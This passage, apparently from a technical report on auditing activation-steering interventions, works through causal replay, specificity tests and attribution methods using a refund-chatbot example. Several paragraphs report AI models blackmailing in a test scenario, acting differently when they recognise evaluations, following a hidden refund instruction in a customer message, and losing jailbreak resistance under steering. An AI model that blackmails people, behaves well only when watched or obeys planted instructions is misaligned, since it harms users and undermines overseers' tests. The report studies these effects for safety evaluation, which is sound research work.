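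The engineer then runs the unsteered model with this noise. Each attempt gives one token the model might have produced without steering, and for the refund token about 60% of attempts give "replacement". Inferring the noise therefore recovers PN, but not whether this particular token would have been different without steering. As *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out, such counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token that actually appeared. Here the probability of "refund" rises from 0.20 to 0.40, because seeing "refund" is evidence that the noise favored it.

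### What counterfactual replays found about side effects

Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to test whether interventions leave unrelated text alone. Their alterations to GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b included two edits to the weights, one to make the models place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris and one to make them place koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. They also steered activations towards truthfulness or from one gender to the other. For each alteration, the original model continued the openings of 500 Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens. The researchers then inferred the noise behind each continuation and ran the altered model with the same noise. Without the alteration, that noise would reproduce the original continuation, so every difference comes from the alteration.

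Even the weight edits, which were the most precise, changed the text by 10 to 15%, measured as the share of the text that must be changed to turn one version into the other. That figure includes words that changed only because the edit had changed other words, so it overstates how many token choices the edit altered directly, but it is the relevant figure for a person who receives the text. The shop's intervention could likewise affect replies about opening hours even though its record mentions only refunds.

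The researchers also took 75 sentences in which GPT2-XL had placed the Louvre in Paris and regenerated them with the edited weights. Only 54.6% of the new versions placed it in Rome, and the rest still named Paris, although a log would show the edit active in all 75. Some sentences also changed in other ways. In one, the museum's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and its named founder changed to a pope.

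Later work has applied shared noise to other problems. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) runs two models, such as a small and a larger Llama, with the same random draws so that differences in luck don't affect the comparison. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses Gumbel noise to generate counterfactual versions of student writing.

### Two interventions that would each have been enough

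The but-for test has a well-known weakness that matters when a service runs more than one intervention. Suppose the model always picks the most probable token, so that chance plays no role. Without any intervention, the logit of "refund" is 1 below that of "replacement", a margin of −1. The service amplifies one feature at layer 15 and another at layer 20, and each amplification adds 2 to the margin.

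| Layer 15 | Layer 20 | Margin | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 3 | "refund" |
| off | on | 1 | "refund" |
| on | off | 1 | "refund" |
| off | off | −1 | "replacement" |

If the engineer removes only one of the interventions, the model still writes "refund", but if the engineer removes both, it doesn't. Neither intervention passes the but-for test, even though together they caused the word. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that overdetermination affects neural network research broadly, because researchers usually change one component at a time and so systematically miss causes that have a substitute.

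Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of actual cause that handles such cases. In Halpern's 2015 version, X is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if one holds them at the values they actually had and changes X, the outcome does not happen.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

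When the set in condition 2 is empty, the condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. In the table, the layer 15 intervention alone fails condition 2, because switching it off while holding layer 20 at its actual value, on, still gives a margin of 1. Switching both interventions off gives −1, so together they meet the condition. The cause is therefore the pair, and each intervention is part of it.

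The earlier versions, from 2001 and 2005, allow us to set other variables to values they did not actually have. If we switch off the intervention at layer 20, the one at layer 15 determines the word, because the margin is 1 with it and −1 without it. Under those versions, each intervention is a cause in its own right.

The 2015 version distinguishes this case from one where the margin starts at −3. In that second case, the margin is 1 with both interventions and −1 with either alone, so the refund requires both, and each is a but-for cause. To prevent the refund, an engineer has to remove both interventions in the first case but only one in the second.

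The definition also handles backups. Suppose the service switches on the layer 20 intervention only if the one at layer 15 is off, and that layer 15's ran and layer 20's didn't. If the engineer replays the reply without the layer 15 intervention, the backup starts and the model writes "refund" anyway, so under the but-for test neither intervention is a cause. Halpern discusses the same structure with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first, but Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Condition 2 solves the problem by holding the backup at its actual value, off. Removing the layer 15 intervention then gives a margin of −1, so that intervention is the cause. The engineer can only do this if the record shows that a backup existed and stayed off.

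Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition of causation right and can only show that one is useful. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but says dozens of papers have tried to improve on them, and it compares twelve definitions. The verdict also depends on the choice of variables. If the causal model of the refund case includes a separate variable for whether the word arose through layer 15 alone, layer 20 alone or both, each intervention becomes a full cause even under the 2015 version. An engineer who reports the results of all four runs doesn't have to choose a definition, because readers can apply the one they prefer.

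Testing every combination of two interventions takes four runs, and testing every combination of ten takes 1,024. A log with a separate intervention for each of 200 tokens has more combinations than anybody could run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses Shapley values, which average the difference that each step makes over many orders of adding the steps. Shah's software is for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in several steps, but the same calculation works for interventions. If either refund intervention is enough on its own to produce the output, the one added first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.5.

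Shah tested the method on an artificial system where a failure required two steps to go wrong. The method assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant step about 0, for a total of 0.909, where the exact answer was 0.91. This confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence of how well the method works on real agents. The equal split also loses information, because each intervention would again have received 0.5 if the margin had started at −3 and the output had required both.

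### Once one token differs

So far, the outcome has been one word after a fixed text. In a longer reply, changing a single token changes the input for everything that follows. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B generate a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a golden island. They then replaced "Lyra" with "Maeve" and regenerated the story with the same noise. The first regenerated sentence was identical to the original. The texts began to differ in the next sentence, at a minor phrase about sighting the island. Lyra loses everything in the original story, but Maeve is reunited with her lost love in the new one.

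In a log with one entry per token, such as the one kept by Control Reinforcement Learning, the entry for token 9 records the feature that the policy chose based on the first eight tokens. If an engineer removes the intervention at token 3 and token 4 comes out differently, that feature was chosen for different text. The engineer can apply it at token 9 anyway, let the policy choose again, or switch off all later interventions. These are three different counterfactuals and can lead to three different replies.

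The stored noise has a similar problem. The draw for position 9 may have determined the choice between "refund" and "replacement" in the original, but in the new text it might determine the choice between "the" and "your". The replay still has a definite result, but after the first difference the shared noise does less to keep the two texts comparable.

It also becomes important to state the outcome exactly. The probabilities 0.50 and 0.20 hold the opening "We can offer you a" fixed, although the intervention may have helped produce it. In the table, the first row is the original example and the other probabilities are invented:

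| Outcome | With the intervention | Without it | Range for PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refund" follows "We can offer you a" | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.6 to 1 |
| The reply begins "We can offer you a refund" | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.9 to 1 |
| The reply offers a refund in any words | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.92 |

If the model writes that opening with a probability of 0.40 when the intervention is on and 0.10 when it is off, the probabilities in the second row are 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 and 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The record therefore strongly supports the claim that the intervention caused this sentence, but only weakly supports the claim that it caused a refund offer. The manager has to honour the offer however the model phrased it, so only the last row matters for the shop's money.

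An intervention at a single token can have different total and direct effects on a later token. To find how much the addition at "We", the first token of the reply, affected "refund" in total, the engineer removes the addition there and lets the model generate everything after "We" again. To find the direct effect, the engineer removes the addition but keeps the words "can offer you a" fixed, and reads the probability of "refund". Any change in that probability must have come through the network's internal state, since the words are the same. If the probability drops only from 0.50 to 0.48 with the words fixed, but a free replay produces "We will send a new kettle", the addition has almost no direct effect on "refund", even though the customer would not have been offered a refund without it.

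Chatzi and colleagues measured both the total and direct effects of sex on income in their census data. For the total effect, they regenerated all the entries that came after sex, including occupation. For the direct effect, they regenerated only income and kept the other entries. Both effects were moderate, but the total effect varied more from person to person.

A total effect measured with fresh random numbers can be misleading. If an agent repeats an early step and everything after it, the later steps also get new draws, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to change the outcome. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which repeating the choice still makes a measurable difference, and treats that as the point where the outcome was settled. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to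 pay, calls the payment tool and writes a confirmation. Shah's method identifies the decision to pay as the cause, even though the tool call executes the refund.

An engineer can establish the total effect only by replaying the run from the intervention to the final outcome, because linking short steps together can give the wrong answer. In Mueller's example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards her, and she survives because she ducks, but she would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, an intervention may change the opening of a reply, and "refund" may depend on that opening, even though the unsteered reply would have led to a refund in another way.

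### What a record needs for a causal claim

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that nobody should claim an agent acted "because of" something in its history without running the same agent again from the same restored state, with only that part of the history changed. Reading the finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. Similarly, finding feature 4,217 in a log next to the word "refund" doesn't establish that the feature caused the model to write that word.

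A replay can still be a poor test of what caused an output. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step and counts the step as responsible if at least one turns a failure into a success. It reruns all later steps where possible; otherwise it predicts their results, so it doesn't observe what would have happened. Trying more replacements also gives each step more chances to be counted as responsible. *ReplayRCA* (2026) states that its score rewards finding a change that works, and that such a change need not be the earliest cause. In the refund case, strongly suppressing "refund" at the last layer would prevent the word whether or not feature 4,217 had contributed anything. To test the recorded intervention, the engineer has to remove only that intervention.

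The engineer also has to show that the replay reproduces the original output when nothing changes. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) separately examines which reconstructed situations are accurate enough for causal analysis. It describes how ReplayRCA compares each changed action with a placebo, a run that restores the same state and repeats the original action. For the refund reply, the placebo is a replay with the intervention on. If that replay doesn't produce "refund", the engineer can't use the result with the intervention off to tell whether the intervention caused the reply.

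The intervention record from earlier in the report already contains the model, the update rule, the prompt and a seed. To support a claim about what caused the word, it needs several more entries:

| Addition | Entry for the refund reply |
|---|---|
| Outcome | "refund" as the sixth token, after "We can offer you a" |
| Sampling algorithm | Gumbel noise added to the logits; highest total wins |
| Random state | generator state before each token |
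| Alternative | the addition of 6d switched off at every token of the reply, with the recorded words kept up to "a" |
| Other interventions | none active; no backup rules |
| Placebo replay | "refund" in 20 of 20 runs at different batch sizes |
| Replay without the intervention | "replacement" in 20 of 20 runs, ahead by 0.59 |
| Probabilities | 0.50 with the intervention, 0.20 without it; PN from 0.6 to 1 |

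In the unsteered run, the two totals differ by 0.59. Rounding differences between batch sizes are usually far smaller, so they are unlikely to reverse the result. If the lead were 0.001, the word could change from one replay to the next, and the engineer should report the range for PN instead of a yes or no.

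## Did the intervention work through the concept named in the record?

A replay can establish that adding 6d made the model write "refund". Although the record names the direction "offering a refund", the replay doesn't test whether the intervention worked by strengthening that idea inside the model. The same vector could have produced the word in other ways.

The intervention could have disturbed the model in general. If the model can only continue with "refund" or "replacement", a disturbance that wiped out its preference between the two words would also give each a probability of 0.50. The direction could also contain an artefact of how it was built. If the example replies that offered refunds began with an apology more often than the others, a direction built from these examples would partly represent apologizing. Or the direction could make the word "refund" more likely whatever the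 sentence means, including after "We cannot offer you a". An effect is specific to the degree that the named direction produces it and other disturbances of similar size don't.

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) accept that a feature stands for a concept only if it is reliably active when the concept appears in the input and changing it changes the part the concept plays in the output. They repeated Anthropic's feature experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and could steer the model, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. A label like the one on feature 4,217 covers only the condition about the input.

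### Comparing directions at the same dose

To rule out a general disturbance, researchers add other directions and check whether these have the same effect. They usually choose random directions of the same length. But length is a poor measure of dose, because the later layers react strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead match directions by how much they change the model's output on unrelated text. They measure that change as a KL divergence:

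KL = sum of p(w) · ln(p(w) / q(w)) over all tokens w

Here p is the model's probability for a token without the added direction, and q is the probability with it. In a choice between two words, raising the less likely one from 0.20 to 0.40 gives a KL of 0.09. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every direction until the average KL on a set of neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. They used only those prompts to set the strength, so nobody could tune it to improve the result on the behavior under test. For small interventions, the KL grows roughly with the square of the strength.

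The direction they tested was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. They built it by contrastive activation addition (CAA), which takes pairs of opposite examples, subtracts one activation from the other in each pair, and averages the differences. Added at layer 28, the direction shifted the logits towards the intended answer by 4.23 on average over 128 test items. They compared it with three families of 320 directions each:

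- random directions, which can point anywhere;
- subspace directions, which are random within the eight dimensions along which the model's activations vary most;
- sign-randomized directions, built from the same pairs after a coin flip for each pair decided which example to subtract from which.

The sign-randomized family was meant to be the hardest to beat, because it keeps the data and the method and removes only the consistent labeling. These are the results:

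| Comparison family | 95% of effects lie below | Directions that beat 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Cosine of at least 0.5 with the tested direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

Luo and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01 in advance, so the tested direction passed against the first two families and failed against the third.

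### Why the coin-flip directions resemble the original

The cosines in the last column of the table make that failure harder to interpret. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. A quarter of the sign-randomized directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the direction they were meant to contrast with.

An extreme case shows how this happens. Suppose every pair had exactly the same difference vector. Whatever the coins showed, the average would be a multiple of that vector, and after rescaling it would be either the original direction or its exact opposite (unless heads and tails cancelled out). Real pairs differ, so the resemblance is weaker. Luo and colleagues predict its extent with

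A = √(average of (dᵢ · u)²) / √(average of |dᵢ|²)

where dᵢ is the difference vector of pair i and u is the tested direction scaled to length 1. A approximates the standard deviation of the cosines. Here it was 0.606 and the measured value was 0.577, compared with 0.014 for random directions. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't necessarily help. In 21 combinations of data set, model and layer, the standard deviation was never below 0.44, although all the models came from two related Qwen series.

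The p-value is still valid under its own assumption, which is that if the labeling made no difference, either example in a pair could equally well have been the positive one. It measures how often random labels do as well as the real ones. But the four directions that beat the original were very similar to it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93, so their results are no evidence that an unrelated direction would work equally well. The original would have passed the test if only two such directions had beaten it. The comparison can't distinguish the tested direction from similar ones, so it supports a narrower claim about specificity than its design suggests.

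The results for all 960 comparison directions are more informative than the verdicts. Random directions had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the full effect, so almost any disturbance of this size would have produced about that much. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the original, or some 73 degrees away from it, had 73% of the full effect. Those with a cosine of about 0.9 had 97%, and the exact opposite of the original gave −3.90. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, but a wide range of directions would have produced most of it. Luo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the main results, and it covers one behavior at one layer of one model.

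The direction failed the second condition, which covered the items where steering helped least, against all three families. The seventh-lowest of the 128 effects was −1.5, meaning that steering made some answers worse. Nobody knows how often a truly specific direction would pass this condition, so the failure is weak evidence against specificity.

To test whether the gate could be passed at all, Luo and colleagues ran positive controls with 999 directions per family and 512 test items. A direction that makes a model continue English text in French passed every condition in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A direction for less toxic text, which they expected to do worse, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. The gate can therefore be passed, but none of the three passes held under a check that allowed a slight departure from the assumption about the pairs. These controls also used a more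 balanced way of flipping signs, so they don't show that the coin-flip comparison above was fair.

### Less sycophantic or merely contrary

The direction might represent disagreement rather than honesty, even if it had outperformed every comparison family. In the example pairs used to build it, the answer that Luo and colleagues wanted always began with "No" and the other answer with "Yes". On a test where the user is always wrong, disagreeing would score as well as being honest.

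They therefore wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one where the user is wrong and one where the user is right. They steered both models and scored the answers in two ways, giving four sets of results. Steering improved the score with mistaken users in all four. In three of them it also lowered the score with users who were right, as expected from a direction that makes the model contradict people. The exception was Qwen when scored on complete answer choices, but its accuracy with mistaken users fell from 79.7% to 78.1%.

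In freely written answers rated by three people, DeepSeek gave the correct fact to mistaken users 17.2 percentage points more often with steering, and did no worse with users who were right. Qwen barely changed. The earlier scores had made DeepSeek seem merely contrary, so changing the measurement can reverse the conclusion about what a direction does.

### The meaning of an answer or its letter

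A direction can pick up other accidental patterns from its data set. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) concluded that steering vectors needed more work before they could reliably produce the desired behavior. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier findings that spurious biases account for a substantial part of steering's effect on individual inputs, and that steering towards some concepts has the opposite of the intended effect.

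In multiple-choice questions, such a bias could be toward the letter of the answer. Control Reinforcement Learning's gains on MMLU came mostly from getting the model to print a valid letter. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a method they call Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation to test whether a direction can favor a particular letter over the meaning attached to it.

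The questions in Gao and colleagues' main data set, NormBank, are about whether a behavior is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. Gao and colleagues built CAA directions from prompts where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters without changing the directions, the questions or the strength. If A now means expected, the direction built for "expected" should push the model toward A if it represents the concept, but still toward C if it represents the old letter.

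The table gives the average over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each value is the change in the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities, after subtracting the effect of random directions of the same length:

| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
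| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the steering appears very successful, because 4.63 corresponds to multiplying the ratio by about 100. The second and third rows are the clearest test, since every meaning has a new letter there. In those rows, the old letter still gained by a factor of about 20, and the intended meaning lost slightly. In the last three rows, one meaning keeps its letter, so the two columns partly measure the same thing.

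Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. A direction that had favored C also favored Z and 3, though less strongly, so it seems to represent something like "the third label". It did not simply favor whichever option was in the third row. Qwen2.5 7B was an exception, since steering it followed the options' meaning more than their labels on average across all these variations.

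When Gao and colleagues read the activations at the end of the scenario, before the prompt had listed any options, the shift in probability towards the old letter fell from 0.218 to 0.004. The shift towards the meaning was tiny in both cases (0.017 and 0.007), so reading the activations earlier removed the artefact but did not produce a direction that worked.

They also found the few dimensions at that layer that most affect the choice between letters, and split each direction into a part inside those dimensions and a part outside. The inside part had 15.4% of the squared length but kept 96.3% of the shift towards the old letter, while the outside part kept 1.0%. An engineer who inspected only the full vector could miss this, because most of it has little effect on the choice between letters.

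Steering sometimes follows the meaning instead of the letter. On MNLI, a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, it followed the letter in three of the four models, with Qwen again the exception. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model judges actions as bad, OK or good, the average followed the meaning under all five new assignments. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, because Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers on Social Chemistry 101, and on NormBank the meaning also had a slight advantage halfway through the models.

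Tests on free text can also give different results from multiple-choice tests. Gao and colleagues tested published directions for Llama 2. The refusal direction had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but no detectable effect on written replies. The sycophancy direction failed the multiple-choice test but did make written replies more sycophantic. A multiple-choice score that supports a record's label is therefore weak evidence that the label holds for an assistant that writes to customers.

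### Effects on everything else

Steering along a direction can have the intended effect and still change other behavior. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an evaluation of steering has to measure the target behavior over a range of strengths, the behaviors that should stay the same, and any general loss of ability. Most studies don't measure the behaviors that should stay the same.

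In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They also tested general ability, refusal of harmful requests, and refusal of the same harmful requests with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safeguards. On Llama 3.1 8B, five steering methods raised compliance with the harmless requests from 0.84 to between 0.88 and 0.94. The share of safe responses to plain harmful requests was 0.97 before steering and changed by at most 0.10. When the requests included a jailbreak, steering lowered that share from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36.

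One of the five methods removes the component that affects refusal of harmful requests, and it failed too. Goyal and Daumé found that a jailbreak moves the activations for a harmful request close to those for harmless ones. A direction that makes the model more likely to comply with harmless requests then does the same for the disguised harmful one. They didn't test SAE features, so the size of the effect may be different for those. But the result shows that tests on ordinary prompts can miss a serious side effect.

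Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, did test features. They used Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a request such as "be funny", generates contrasting examples, and selects several SAE features and their values. They tried 14 such requests on 171 MMLU questions, and a language model rated the reasoning for the requested behavior and for coherence. They compared this with putting the request in the prompt:

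| Model | Measure | No request | Request in the prompt | Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Behavior (up to 5) | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| | Coherence (up to 5) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| | Accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Behavior (up to 5) | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| | Coherence (up to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| | Accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that the steering itself causes the damage, since asking for the same behavior in the prompt did no harm. This comparison is weaker than it seems because the prompts hardly changed the behavior, especially in the larger model. Part of the loss in accuracy may also come from answers that lacked the required tag, which counted as wrong. Still, the drop in coherence is too large to dismiss, and steering the smaller model to be educational lowered its accuracy to 24.7%, about what guessing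 would give. Someone who saw only the features and the behavior score in a record would count these runs as successes.

### Developers' own steering experiments

Developers also use steering in safety tests, and some of their conclusions depend on the steering changing only the concept it targets. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than it otherwise would. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses steering experiments that Anthropic ran on this evaluation awareness before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations related to evaluation awareness and measured how the model's behavior changed in a range of alignment tests. The LessWrong post *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* quotes this from the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests.

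If a model behaves worse when researchers steer it away from recognizing a test, its good behavior may have depended on that recognition. But this inference only works if the steering acted through evaluation awareness, which researchers can check by steering with something unrelated. Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news article, reports that a team at the UK AI Security Institute did this with GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a test scenario that gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone. One control direction came from the difference between two sentences about placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf. According to Smith, it changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a direction for evaluation awareness did. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards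 the top shelf it never did and often stated that it was in a test.

If a direction happens to push the model slightly towards blackmail, its reverse will tend to push the other way, so the opposite results don't show that the shelf direction has a hidden connection with blackmail. The SteerCheck results also suggest that a small overlap with an effective direction is enough for a large effect. A single unrelated control is therefore a poor baseline. Hundreds of controls, matched by KL, would show how often an arbitrary direction does as well as the named one. Smith reports that the UK team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real effects of evaluation awareness, but wants more evidence before anyone relies on them.

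A named direction may also combine several concepts. In a replication posted in response to *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a reader split one direction into a part for who evaluates the model and a part for the criterion used. The unsteered model scored 19 for power-seeking, and the original direction raised this to 33. The evaluator part alone raised it to 42, while the criterion part lowered it to 13. A random direction gave 24. The reader calls the work rushed, and differences of five or six points could be noise, but the two parts combined under one name had clearly different effects.

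### Entries for a claim about specificity

The shop can't copy SteerCheck exactly, because feature 4,217 comes from an SAE and has no example pairs whose signs an engineer could flip. The closest substitute is a set of other features from the same SAE, which share its training and typical directions. The shop should separately compare features with related labels, such as "offering a discount", to see whether the effect is specific to refunds or comes from generosity in general.

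To support the claim that the intervention worked through the concept in its label, the record needs these additional entries, with invented values:

| Entry | Example for feature 4,217 |
|---|---|
| Dose | 6d gives a KL of 0.14 over 16 tokens on 256 neutral prompts; hash of the prompts |
| Comparison directions | 320 random directions, 320 other features and 10 with related labels, each adjusted to a KL of 0.14; seeds and feature numbers |
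| Similarity | cosine of each comparison direction with d |
| Target effect | change in the log-odds of offering a refund for d, −d and every comparison direction |
| Other wordings | the same effect in German replies and in offers to "return your money"; change in "refund" after "We cannot offer you a" |
| General ability | accuracy on questions about products and opening hours; coherence |
| Related behavior | refunds offered where the shop's policy excludes them |
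| Behavior under pressure | the same measure with customers who misstate the policy |

The dose has to be based on the strength that the service used. An engineer who matched every direction at a KL of 0.10 would have tested feature 4,217 at a lower strength than the service applied when the model wrote the customer's reply.

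## What happened between the altered feature and the output?

The record of the refund reply describes a change at layer 15. If the shop's model has 26 layers, eleven more layers process the altered vector before the model computes its logits. Each of them can pass 6d along, respond to it by adding something new, or cancel part of it. The record and the two probabilities, 0.50 with the intervention and 0.20 without it, would be the same in every case. An engineer who has replayed the reply knows that the addition made a difference, but not which later parts of the model that difference depended on. Those parts matter for predicting the effect on another prompt, or for removing a side effect while keeping the intended effect.

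### Direct and indirect effects

Layers only add to the residual stream, so 6d can reach the last layer unchanged and shift the logits there, which is its direct effect. It can also have an indirect effect, where a later layer responds to 6d by adding another vector that shifts the logits. Researchers call the part that responds a mediator.

A small invented network has one path of each kind:

M = max(0, 0.5x − 1)

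Y = −1.4 + 0.1x + 0.4M

Here x is the strength of the addition (0 or 6), M is the activity of a unit in layer 20, and Y is the logit of "refund" minus the logit of "replacement". With the intervention off, M is 0 and Y is −1.4. With it on, M is 2 and Y is 0.

To measure the direct effect, the engineer saves M from the unsteered run and writes it into the steered run, so only the direct path can carry the change. To measure the indirect effect, the engineer writes M from the steered run into the unsteered run.

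| x on the direct path | M | Y | Probability of "refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0 (held) | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 2 (held) | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |

The direct effect on Y is 0.6 and the indirect effect is 0.8, which add up to the total of 1.4. The direct path alone raises the probability by 0.11 and the indirect path alone by 0.16, but together they raise it by 0.30, which is more than the sum of 0.27. A claim that "most of the effect went through layer 20" therefore needs to specify whether the effect is measured in Y or in probability.

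Paths can also interact. If a unit in layer 24 responded only when both 6d and M were present, and nothing else carried the change, each path alone would have an effect of zero, but the total effect could still be 1.4. A real model has too many possible mediators to test every combination, so the methods below search for the important ones with less computation, though each involves a trade-off.

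### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a map of the computation behind one output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens, and each arrow has a number showing how much one node contributed to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic described the method in *Circuit Tracing*.

The method starts with a replacement model, in which features from a network called a cross-layer transcoder replace the feed-forward parts. A transcoder predicts the output of a feed-forward part, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input. "Cross-layer" means that each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement had the same most probable next token as the original on only about half the prompts.

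Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement for a single prompt in two ways. They add an error node at every layer and token, which supplies whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors applied between layers at their values from the original model. The attention patterns determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected replacement then gives the same output as the original on that prompt, and each feature's pre-activation is the sum of the contributions to it.

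Both corrections leave gaps in the graph. An error node has arrows leading out of it but none leading in. If much of the push towards "refund" came from an error node at layer 19, the graph would show that layer 19 contributed, but not what caused that contribution. Freezing attention hides a feature's effect on attention itself. Suppose adding 6d made an attention head in layer 18 draw on the shop's returns policy instead of the word "kettle". The graph would show information arriving from the policy, but it would have no arrow from 6d to the change in attention, even if that change was the intervention's main effect.

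A complete graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it, keeping the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. Pruning can remove many weak contributions that together have a strong effect, so the pruned graph may look simpler than the computation was.

The small network shows why such a graph needs testing. With the intervention on, each unit of x raises M by 0.5, and each unit of M raises Y by 0.4. Multiplying along the arrows gives the path through M a contribution of 6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2. But switching the intervention off lowers Y by only 0.8 along that path, because M can't fall below zero. The arrows describe the connections correctly at the recorded values, but multiplying along them overestimates the effect of removing the addition.

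For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis. They alter features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. For the refund reply, an engineer would build the graph from the steered run, include 6d as an extra source, and test the strongest paths from it.

### Scoring features for one completion

A cheaper method skips the map and applies attribution scores, which engineers also use to select features, to a finished piece of text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how researchers at OpenAI do this. For each feature direction dᵢ, they consider how much less probable the completion would become if the activation had only its average component along dᵢ. Their SAE typically has 2 million features, and running the model once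 for each would be too expensive, so they estimate the change from a slope:

δᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ)((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here aₜ is the activation at prompt token t in a middle layer, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient gₜ is the slope of the log-loss, which falls as the completion becomes more probable. Suppose the completion is the single word "refund", with a probability of 0.50. If the slope along dᵢ is −0.2 and the activation is 1.0 above average in that direction, the score is 0.2. Removing that excess would lower the probability to about 0.50 × e^−0.2 = 0.41.

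A feature scores highly only if it was unusually active and the completion was sensitive to it. To focus on one behavior, Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the scores over the prompt's tokens and subtract the scores for a second completion, which answers the same prompt but lacks the behavior. They then average the differences over many such pairs.

They tried this on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. They used 35 pairs of completions for the first and 148 for the second. In each case they steered with the 100 top-scoring features, one at a time. Many of these features reduced the behavior in the affected model when suppressed, or produced it in a separate, well-behaved model when amplified. On average, these features had a larger effect than features chosen because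 their activity differed most between the affected and well-behaved models.

The same feature ranked first in both cases. It activates on heated political argument, and amplifying it makes the model write provocative, often violent text. It was also the strongest feature for steering the model towards either behavior, with reported increases of 53% in misalignment and 40% in inappropriate endorsement.

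These experiments show that the scores are good at finding features that affect a behavior. They are weaker evidence that the scores are accurate for any one completion, because steering raises or lowers a feature while a model writes new text, and half the tests used a different model. The score also combines every path from the middle layer to the output, so in the small network it would estimate the total effect of x without separating the direct path from the path through M.

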